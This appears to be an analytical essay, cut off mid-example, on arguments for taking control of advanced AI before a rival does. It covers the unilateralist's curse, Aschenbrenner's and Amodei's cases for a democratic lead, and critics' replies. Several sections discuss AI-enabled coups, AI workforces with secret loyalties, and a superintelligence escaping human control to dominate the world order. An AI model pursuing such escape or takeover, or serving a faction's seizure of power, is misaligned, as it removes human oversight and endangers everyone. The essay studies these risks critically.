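# Preemption arguments for taking control of advanced AI before a worse actor does

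## What the preemption argument claims and what the unilateralist's curse is

A preemption argument holds that one should take control of a technology because a worse actor otherwise will. Company founders, government officials and people who want democracies to lead in AI have applied it to advanced AI, meaning systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Here, a faction is any party able to bid for control of such systems, whether a company, a government, a coalition or a group inside one of these.

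A result about group decisions gives some reason to distrust the preemption argument. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several well-meaning agents can each take a drastic step alone, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens, so the group takes the step too often. They called this the unilateralist's curse. It is unclear whether the curse applies to AI. Every faction can tell itself that a worse one is coming, which suggests that it does, but the curse and the preemption argument start from different assumptions about what makes the step good or bad.

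### The five premises

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, made the preemption argument to Elon Musk in an email of 25 May 2015. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and the two co-founded OpenAI that December.

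The email is a few casual lines, and it leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Altman did not explain why Google would be a bad first developer, why his own group would be a better one, or why nothing short of building the technology would help. Spelled out in the voice of the faction that makes it, the full argument has five premises:

1. Some faction will soon gain decisive control of advanced AI.
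2. Our holding back will not prevent that.
3. The faction likely to gain control in our place is worse than we are.
4. We would use the control better, and we would not lose control of the AI itself.
5. No milder measure would do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive domain. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that a sole controller of AGI could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that controller is, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. These match the first three premises fairly well, but none corresponds to the last two, about keeping control of the AI and the failure of milder measures, which are the ones the paper disputes.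 It grants all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still concludes that racing is unwise, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe and cooperation would secure most of the benefits. An advocate of preemption therefore has to defend the last two premises as well as the first three.

How much the argument can justify depends heavily on what "decisive" means. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. For example, a nuclear power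 can devastate a rival without being able to govern it. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also includes duration, since the holder must be able to get its preferred outcome by every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely.

It is unclear whether AI could deliver such a thing. Patell and Guest point out that the holder would first have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the question for the group Convergence Analysis, offers a cruder comparison. Industrial states have never managed to impose their will in a morally acceptable way on the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal with stone-age technology. Mateusz more or less concedes that nobody has tried very hard, but the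 example does show that being much more powerful does not guarantee the ability to dictate terms. The main reason to think AI could make a difference here is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a loop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in that event. President Trump assumed that winning would be decisive in his slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If a lead is not decisive, a country that loses the race can recover.

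The premise about holding back contains two claims that advocates tend to conflate: that the others will carry on if we stop, and that they will not speed up because we go ahead. Altman's "almost definitely not" addresses only the first. Mateusz doubts the second, and argues that an openly declared American project to dominate the world through AI could provoke the Chinese project it was meant to forestall, much as the American bomb spurred the Soviet one. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the premise more carefully in *Against SURA* (2026), which rejects the view that a safety-minded AI company must stop alone even if the race goes on without it. He would rather such companies stay ahead and then use their lead for safety research at the last possible moment. But he treats this as the fallback if the world fails to agree on a global pause, which he thinks offers the best chance of survival,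 so he does not claim that the race is unstoppable.

The preemption argument depends on whom the other actor would be worse for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate a self-interested version, in which a nation races because a dominant rival would threaten it, from a moral version, in which its victory must be much better for the world. The self-interested version is easier to establish, but it applies to both sides, since each has good reason to fear domination by the other. The moral version can be true of at most one side, even if both sincerely believe it. The comparison also has to be with whoever would likely take control otherwise, so a company that would otherwise lose out to a similar company should compare itself with that company, not a dictatorship.

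The premise about our own use of control has two parts, and either can fail alone. On the technical part, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that a superintelligence that escaped human control could end up at the top of the international order, and it would then matter little who had built it. They also argue that a race pressures competitors to cut safety work, so acting on the preemption argument tends to weaken one of its own premises.

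The other half concerns how power changes the people who hold it. OpenAI's founders faced this problem within two years of starting the company. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the company structure under negotiation gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared this fear, and concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty between states as a "type shift". They argue that a government's present good intentions are weak evidence of how it will act once dominant, because its personnel will change and so may their aims.

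The literature discusses several milder measures, including agreements to slow down, deterrence, and an advance commitment by the United States not to threaten other nations' survival. Patell and Guest, who examine that commitment, do not claim that it is the most promising option, and they think it would be hard to make fully credible. An advocate of preemption has to show that all of these measures are not just difficult but worse bets than taking control, after accounting for how rivals would react to a takeover.

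The argument also works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. But they are hardly independent, since a very fast intelligence explosion would make it more likely both that control is decisive and that slow diplomacy fails. An advocate can also reply that enormous stakes justify acting on modest odds. But the stakes are just as large if the premise about keeping control of the AI turns out to be false.

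### Four degrees of control

Advocates use the preemption argument to justify four things: staying level with a rival, leading it, gaining a decisive strategic advantage over it, and seizing control. Seizing control here means gaining power over advanced AI that others can no longer check or undo. A good argument for one of these does not by itself justify the next.

Staying level with a rival is the easiest goal to defend. The argument for it assumes only that falling behind would be dangerous, even if nobody can gain a decisive advantage. We need not be better than the rival, since two equally unpleasant powers would both have reason to keep up. Bauschard (2026) criticizes the race narrative in *The Race to What?* but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression.

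He questions the case for a lead, asking which capabilities it would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. A lead is worth its risks only if it lasts long enough to be used. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the belief that it will the "durable lead assumption" and cites figures that cast doubt on it. The United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet these advantages had not produced a lasting gap in capability. This counts against the assumption that money and chips guarantee a long lead, though it doesn't settle what would happen in an intelligence explosion, where a short lead might be enough.

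Advocates of preemption need a mechanism that turns a lead into a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the usual one, in which AI itself makes the leader's advantage self-sustaining past some point, and the leader converts it into military means, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a quieter route, in which the leader buys up rare minerals, semiconductor materials or sites for power generation before others see their importance. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. Mateusz notes that the United States had a nuclear edge over the Soviet Union in the 1950s but did not strike Moscow to preserve it. A country that would show the same restraint with AI gains much less from a temporary lead than advocates suggest.

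Seizing control goes further, and the faction that does it may not be the one on whose behalf people argued for it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how a small group, or even one person, could take power with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to do so, in established democracies as well as elsewhere. An AI workforce could be loyal only to a few leaders, or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A nation might therefore build such a system to win before its rivals do, only for a handful of people to use it to rule that nation.

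The demands of the premise about our own good conduct increase most along this scale. If a faction merely leads and is wrong about its own virtue, rivals, courts or voters may still correct it. After a seizure nobody can, so the faction must be right the first time about itself, its successors and the AI. The last premise also becomes more demanding, because the argument now requires every reversible option to fail, including holding a lead and bargaining from it.

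### Preemptive and preventive action

In the study of war, preemptive action responds to an imminent attack, such as enemy forces about to cross the border, while preventive action responds to a threat that may arise later, such as a rival that will be stronger in ten years. By this standard, most preemption arguments about AI are preventive. In May 2015, for example, Google was not about to deploy a world-dominating system. The name "preemption" follows everyday usage, in which to preempt someone is to get there first.

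The difference affects how much evidence an advocate can have. An advocate can observe troops at a border but can only forecast a rival's future AI and intentions. A distant threat also leaves more time to try milder measures, which makes it harder to argue that none would be enough. Much of the pressure to act early comes from the conjecture that an intelligence explosion can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months. Advocates reply that, if this is true, it will be too late to respond by the time the threat is imminent.

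The rival can reason the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if the United States were clearly pulling away from China, China might have an incentive to stop it by force while it still could. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars fought to secure the advantages of AGI and wars fought to deny them to others. According to Patell and Guest, the danger is real even if a decisive advantage is impossible, so long as a foreign government fears it enough. They add that such a government would probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is achievable, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states, and each doubt makes an attack less tempting.

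### The curse as a model

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with an imagined case in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost a degree. None of the nations has bad motives, but the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate in the group.

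The model behind the story is short. There are N agents, and each wants to act if and only if the act would benefit the common good. Its true value is V*, which they do not know. Each agent sees V* plus a random error d, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the sum is above zero. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. When the act is harmful, V* is negative, and an agent wrongly favours it if its error exceeds −V*. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*). The chance that all N agents correctly refrain is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and so the chance that at least one acts is

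1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), then F(1) is about 0.841, and a single agent will mistakenly act 16 percent of the time. With five equally competent agents, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58 percent. It rises to 82 percent with ten agents and 97 percent with twenty. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50 percent at four agents, where the formula gives 49.9 percent.) The largest of five such errors averages about 1.16, so the most optimistic of the five agents will on average rate this harmful act slightly above zero.

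The chance that at least one agent acts depends heavily on how harmful the act is. For five agents, it is 84 percent when V* is −0.5 but 11 percent when V* is −2, so the curse is strongest for steps that are moderately harmful and easy to misjudge. There is no matching problem for good steps. If V* is +1, the group fails to act only when all five agents wrongly decide against it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

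The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure, because the highest bidder is usually the one who has most overestimated the prize. But bidders want the prize for themselves, while the agents in this model want only the common good, so selfishness does not cause the result. Individual bias does not cause it either, because the errors are symmetric around zero and the average estimate is right. The earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, treats both as separate problems. Self-interest can pull an agent away from the common good, and optimism can inflate everyone's estimates, but removing them would leave the curse in place. The same paper proves that the chance of a mistaken act approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the act look good. An agent that finds its motives good and its reasoning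 careful has therefore not shown that it is safe to act.

The same mathematics applies when any one party can block an action. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the state with the lowest opinion of it decides, and good treaties fail too often. An agreement among all factions to hold back from advanced AI could fail in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in such situations should lower their readiness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse.

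A seizure of control over AI resembles the paper's examples in several ways. A few factions might be capable of it, it would affect everyone, and informed people disagree about whether it would do good. But the model assumes that the value of the act is "independent of who undertakes" it. That is reasonable for aerosols, which cool the planet equally whoever releases them. The preemption argument depends on the opposite claim about AI, that the value of taking control depends on who takes it. One of the paper's own cases also strains the assumption. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce a bomb, and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans were probably working on one, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's bomb project. The model doesn't include rivals like the one that prompted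 him to act.

A faction in Rotblat's position compares acting with what it expects to happen if it holds back, which includes the rival's victory. If the rival really is worse, a step that would be harmful in isolation may still be the better choice. But the faction must now estimate its own merits and the rival's faults as well as the value of the step. It can be wrong about all of them, and the rival is making the same estimates from its own side. Does rivalry then remove the unilateralist's curse or make it worse?

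## The case for a democratic lead in AI, in its advocates' words

The most detailed preemption arguments about AI come from people who want democracies to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the case in two long essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a more sweeping version in 2024, and Anthropic released its own in May 2026. All three argue that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) must not take the lead. They differ on how far ahead democracies need to be, and most of their arguments leave some of the five premises undefended.

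### From the entente strategy to a two-year lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a term from a forthcoming paper by the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and denying adversaries chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and, as the carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

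He argued for little of this. He called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" but did not develop the comparison, and he did not ask whether autocracies would slow down if democracies did. He said the coalition would need to make extraordinarily wise decisions about using its power, but he did not say why it would make them. He also did not claim that a lead would be decisive. In a footnote, he predicted that AI would help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. He asked for a lead large enough for military superiority, which the coalition might or might not be able to make permanent.

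Aschenbrenner had gone much further a few months earlier. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, with the weapons gap in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It destroyed more than 3,000 tanks, lost 31, and finished the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

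He also argues that restraint would be useless. China could outbuild American data centres, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms. He thinks a treaty would collapse because the advantage from cheating would be too great. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained no decisive advantage. A ban on superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where whoever broke it first could overpower everyone else. He would therefore negotiate only once it was clear that the United States would win. He would then offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and nonproliferation.

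Aschenbrenner proposes a government project to address the problem of trusting the winner. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that a chief executive with private control of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He argues that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military in check, whereas AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. Allies would add another check under a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent.

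Of the four texts, only Aschenbrenner's argues for all five premises, and its proposal also goes the furthest. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use the term decisive strategic advantage, and compares Amodei's "robust military superiority" with Aschenbrenner's decisive military and economic advantage. These goals differ, because a country can be militarily superior to a rival that can still deter it. Aschenbrenner wants an advantage that no rival could deter, followed by a regime that stops others from building superintelligence. Countries outside the coalition could neither check nor undo this arrangement, so they would find it hard to distinguish from a seizure of control.

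By January 2026 Amodei had moved closer to this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reported that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its successors autonomously. He had played down this feedback loop in 2024, but much of his argument now relied on it, since the leader might use it to pull away from everyone else. He also argued that stopping was untenable. If one company stopped, he wrote, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast because the recipe is so simple, and if all the democracies stopped, autocracies would continue because nobody could make them stop.

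He considered several reasons for calm and rejected them. Nuclear deterrence might fail if AI could find submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. Defences against drones and propaganda would require comparably powerful AI, so democracies would have to keep up. Even a stable balance of power could leave each autocracy free to repress its own people indefinitely. He wanted a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies as well as resist them, which requires more than parity but does not mean eliminating them.

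Anthropic's *2028* (2026) specifies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and most of its evidence concerns whether such a lead is attainable. It cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad, and training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. The paper also argues that the CCP would be a worse leader, citing automated surveillance in Xinjiang and weaker safety practices. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

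The paper is ambiguous about whether a lead would be decisive. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it describes a continuing contest for advantage. But in its favourable scenario, the lead reinforces itself and keeps growing. If there is no finish line, the case for taking large risks to stay ahead is much weaker. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. That seems too harsh on the paper's sections about chips, which cite figures and answer an objection. The criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that whoever builds the best systems will set the world's rules for AI, which Anthropic mostly asserts without supporting.

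### The strongest version

A better argument than any of these texts makes alone can be put together from three of their ideas.

One argument is that a short lead in time can become a very large lead in capability. If two countries' AI follows the same path six months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If an intelligence explosion cuts the doubling time to a month, it is 64 times as capable. The lead is still six months, but it might now be enough to win a war. Amodei worries that the lead will also lengthen. Anthropic's explanation is that extra computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and better models then help design their successors.

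Advocates also argue that AI could make tyranny permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, and some of these people refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police programmed for perfect obedience, with AI systems assessing every citizen for signs of dissent. Amodei and Anthropic make the same point about human enforcers. If they are right, nobody could later undo a dictator's victory. This argument supports the premise that the rival is worse without assuming that American leaders are better people than Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can find and correct its errors.

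Finally, advocates argue that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Aschenbrenner suggests that they might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion. This would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. An advocate can therefore accept all of the critics' warnings about close races and treat them as a reason to get further ahead.

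A lead improves safety only if someone uses it for safety work. An American company with another American company just behind it has no time to spare, however far back China is. Both authors recognize this problem. Aschenbrenner would merge the labs into his government project, and Amodei would put the companies under common rules, a plan he developed in his essays on pacing in autumn 2026. The argument also assumes that building a large lead doesn't reduce safety more than the lead later improves it.

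### Can a lead become decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates seem to imagine that some level gives its holder dominance over everyone below, including a rival just one level down. Dominance may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A rival has several ways to keep the gap small. It can steal the leader's model. People generally place AI companies at two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means withstanding a top-priority operation by a major state. A rival can also distil the model through ordinary access, or sabotage or bomb the data centre. Even a leader that avoids all this needs to manufacture weapons in large numbers, which slow progress in robotics could delay.

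The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels before a rival had time to react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires some person or group to remain in control of the AI, and that such rapid progress makes losing control more likely. The conditions that make a decisive advantage easiest to reach may therefore also make its human owners least likely to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI could also improve the leader's security.

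Bauschard calls the step from a better model to military domination an "incomplete link chain", because AI-driven drones also need minerals, components, factories, energy and trained engineers. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more of its factories and vehicles. Anthropic accepts in its paper that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster, but it offers a partial answer with an example of harm that requires no factories. Its Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure, which would have been a serious blow but far short of world domination.

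Recent experience gives little sign of a runaway leader. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that Chinese models took four of the top six places by use on the OpenRouter leaderboard in April 2026, and that the favourite model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also considers it unlikely that either country will hold a lead long enough to spread its values unchallenged. But popularity depends on price as well as capability, and the advocates' claim is about what happens once AI does most of the research. *China won't win the AI race* calls the idea of a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined", which seems right. It adds that a large military advantage, even if not decisive, might still encourage an imperialist power to seize territory.

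A leader would also have to use its advantage. According to an article in Lawfare, a lasting victory would require it to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability ever to do AI research and monitor it continually afterwards, or to threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent subordination. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would reply that they want to offer a generous bargain from a position of strength. But a rival would only give up its own superintelligence if refusing were worse, so the offer still includes a threat. This policy comes closer to a seizure of control the longer the lead has to last.

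### Would the rival race anyway, and would it be worse?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what China would do "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected the trigger to be dramatic leaps in AI, most of them American at that point. If he is right that American progress would draw China into the race, American restraint might at least delay China's entry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the race a potentially self-fulfilling prophecy, and cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support in China's public rhetoric or investment for the view that it was pursuing AGI at speed. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the charge more strongly, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps bring about the dangerous world described.

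The advocates' best reply is that planners have to prepare for a Chinese effort whether or not it has started. By May 2026 Anthropic could also point to official statements from both Beijing and Washington describing a competition. A warning about a race can be accurate once the race is under way, even if the warning helped to start it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They deny that any country is in that situation, but their judgement about China and the United States could go out of date.

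It's also unclear what a Chinese victory would involve. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, notes that advocates shift between different threats. In one, China overthrows and controls the American government. In another, China becomes richer and more prestigious than the United States, as the winner of a cold war would. Only something like the first could justify a race that risked catastrophe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that the relevant question is whether a country is aggressive abroad rather than autocratic at home. It also points out that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of the CCP's AI.

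This is a good objection for Americans thinking only of their own security. It has less force against someone who cares about everybody, because a permanent tyranny over more than a billion people would be terrible even if it never spread beyond China. Aschenbrenner also thinks that China is aggressive, citing its threats against Taiwan and its desire for a China-centred world order, though he admits that he doesn't know the CCP's intentions. However, an American lead may do little for people inside China. Amodei hopes that a coalition could weaken repression there by supplying information and AI services that the authorities cannot block. If it could not, winning would mainly protect everyone else, and the argument would again depend on whether China would use its AI against them.

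### Would the winner control its AI?

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose group works on AI safety, replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that the entente strategy leads to a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one reaches the finish, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks the race to AGI is like this because developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most work on making language models safe trains them not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions.

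If Tegmark is right, neither government would end up in charge. Grace (2026) makes the related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Companies and countries are visibly racing, but that doesn't establish that winning would be worth it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, and calls misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, a real risk. He denies that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he wants democracies to use part of their lead to reduce it. He acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. Bauschard thinks the tension goes deeper, because Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control when he writes about safety, but the same systems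 seem to be obedient tools of the state when he writes about China. An advocate could answer that both outcomes are possible and both are bad. But then the advocate has to subtract the chance that China would lose control of its AI from the chance that China would use it to rule the world, and do the same for the United States.

A commenter on Tegmark's post tried to quantify his disagreement with Amodei. The commenter gave Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervened. Someone with beliefs like these could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of losing control of AI in exchange for a much lower risk of tyranny. Someone who reversed the two ranges would reach Tegmark's conclusion by the same reasoning. The preemption argument also depends on how much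 racing would change either probability, which the commenter doesn't address.

Tegmark's alternative is to develop only "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and developers would have to give quantitative evidence of control before deploying AGI. Regulators limit the failure rate of jet engines to under 0.0001 percent per hour, and he sees no reason to require less of something that might take over the world. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they could press other countries to adopt them. *Please don't win the AI race* instead calls for the United States and China to agree directly on a moratorium, which would later grow into a global accord.

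Another reader objected that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play. Tegmark's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a country that expects AGI to escape control has a selfish reason not to build it. But the proposal works only if both governments expect this. Aschenbrenner argues that leaders who took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also realise how much they could gain by getting it first.

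### Would a dominant coalition stay democratic?

Amodei's list of the actors most likely to use AI to seize power is more even-handed than his strategy might suggest. He ranks them by severity, based on their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. The CCP is first and democracies with advanced AI are second. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines, are third, and AI companies, including his own, are fourth. He writes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but have the computing power and expertise, and that some could influence hundreds of millions of users.

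He puts democracies so high for the same reason he fears autocracies. If a handful of people can run a drone army, a democratic government no longer needs the cooperation of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to turn it on the public. This is also a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's chapter on the government project, because generals who refuse illegal orders are among the safeguards he relies on, and a perfectly obedient robotic army would have no such generals. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and hopes for checks from Congress and allies, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate. The long record of American institutions comes from a state that needed many people to carry out its orders, so it is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't.

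Other critics think the premise already fails. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US government that had just invaded another country. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, whose software helps US immigration authorities track migrants. These complaints concern one government, which voters can replace. Accepting the preemption argument, however, means supporting whoever is in office when the decisive systems arrive, and nobody can schedule that arrival around election results.

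Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions, because they have legitimate defensive uses, but only under close scrutiny, perhaps with oversight from branches of government other than the executive. He doubts that existing law is enough. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public, and AI could turn those recordings into a picture of each citizen's loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation and possibly a constitutional amendment.

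These limits would have to be in force before the systems they govern exist, because a government that already had an obedient army of machines could ignore them. The recommendations in Anthropic's paper four months later include none of these limits. They are to close loopholes in export controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, and promote exports of American AI.

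## Theory: what a rival changes in the unilateralist's curse

Amodei and Aschenbrenner ask whether democracies or the CCP should lead in AI. The unilateralist's curse concerns whether anyone takes a drastic step at all, so it doesn't directly count against their arguments. But a small change to the model adds rivals, and in most cases this makes the curse worse.

### A lower bar for acting

In the original model an agent's baseline, meaning what it expects if it holds back, is zero. Rivals change that. Let q be the chance that another faction seizes control if this one does not, and let R be the value it gives to that outcome. Holding back is then worth q × R, and the faction acts if

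estimated value of its own seizure > q × R.

If a faction fears its rival, R is negative, so the bar for acting drops below zero. A faction that values its own seizure at −1 and its rival's at −3, and puts q at one half, should act, because −1 is above the bar of −1.5.

These numbers are easy to get wrong. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after concluding, according to Bostrom and colleagues, that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Those errors made the baseline look worse than it was and his own side's control look better.

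Economists have studied the same structure in auctions. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a sale in which each losing buyer suffers a harm that depends on who wins, even if that buyer stays out of the auction. How much a buyer will pay therefore depends on who it expects to win otherwise. For example, suppose a country values a missile at 1 and would lose 5 if its enemy got it. If the enemy would otherwise win, the country should pay up to 6, of which 1 is for the missile itself and 5 is to keep it from the enemy. If a harmless bidder would otherwise win, it should pay only up to 1.

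When the harms are large compared with what the good is worth to buyers, the seller in this model does best by collecting payments for not selling to anyone. Something like this happened after the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, agreed to become a non-nuclear state, and received large payments from the countries that feared a sale, including $350 million from the United States in 1994 towards dismantling the weapons. But the model assumes a single owner who can commit to a selling procedure. Advanced AI has no such owner, so the factions would have to make commitments to one another.

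*Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu 1996) shows that, in a related model, some buyers do best by not taking part, even though they still suffer if a rival wins. Fear of a rival is therefore not enough to show that joining the contest is the best response.

### How expectation feeds itself

This example is illustrative and does not come from a published model. Five factions can each seize control of advanced AI. The true value of a seizure is −1, whoever carries it out. Each faction estimates the value of its own seizure with a standard normal error, and expects to win if it tries. If they all ignore their rivals, q is zero and the ordinary curse applies. Each faction then acts 16 percent of the time, and at least one acts 58 percent of the time.

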